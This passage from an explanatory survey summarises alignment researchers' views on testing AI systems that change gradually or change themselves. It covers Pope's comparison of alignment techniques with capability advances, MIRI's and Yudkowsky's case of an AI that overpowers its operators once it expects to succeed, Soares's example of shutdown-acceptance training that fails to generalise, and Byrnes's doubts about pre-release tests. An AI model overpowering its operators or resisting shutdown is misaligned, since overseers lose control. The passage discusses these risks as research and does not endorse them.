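When an AI system changes gradually, the results of one test are more likely to remain informative until the next. Pope considered eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capability, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. For example, methods for training a model on human feedback should still work when developers change how they balance model size against training data. But Pope was judging advances that people had made, and did not test an AI system that was changing itself.

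Gradual improvement can also take a system's abilities across a threshold. MIRI's list gives the example of an AI that could overpower its operators. The AI faces a real choice about whether to do so only once it expects to succeed. Developers could simulate this choice and train the AI to behave well in the simulation, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce narrow fixes that fail in the real situation. Soares similarly imagines a team that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games and wrongly concludes that it will accept being shut down elsewhere.

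Byrnes doubts that tests before release can give high confidence in any system that keeps learning. He compares this to predicting how a person's values will change over decades, which is much harder than predicting their answer to one question. He thinks supervising the system while it works could help more, but only if people can keep up with what it discovers.
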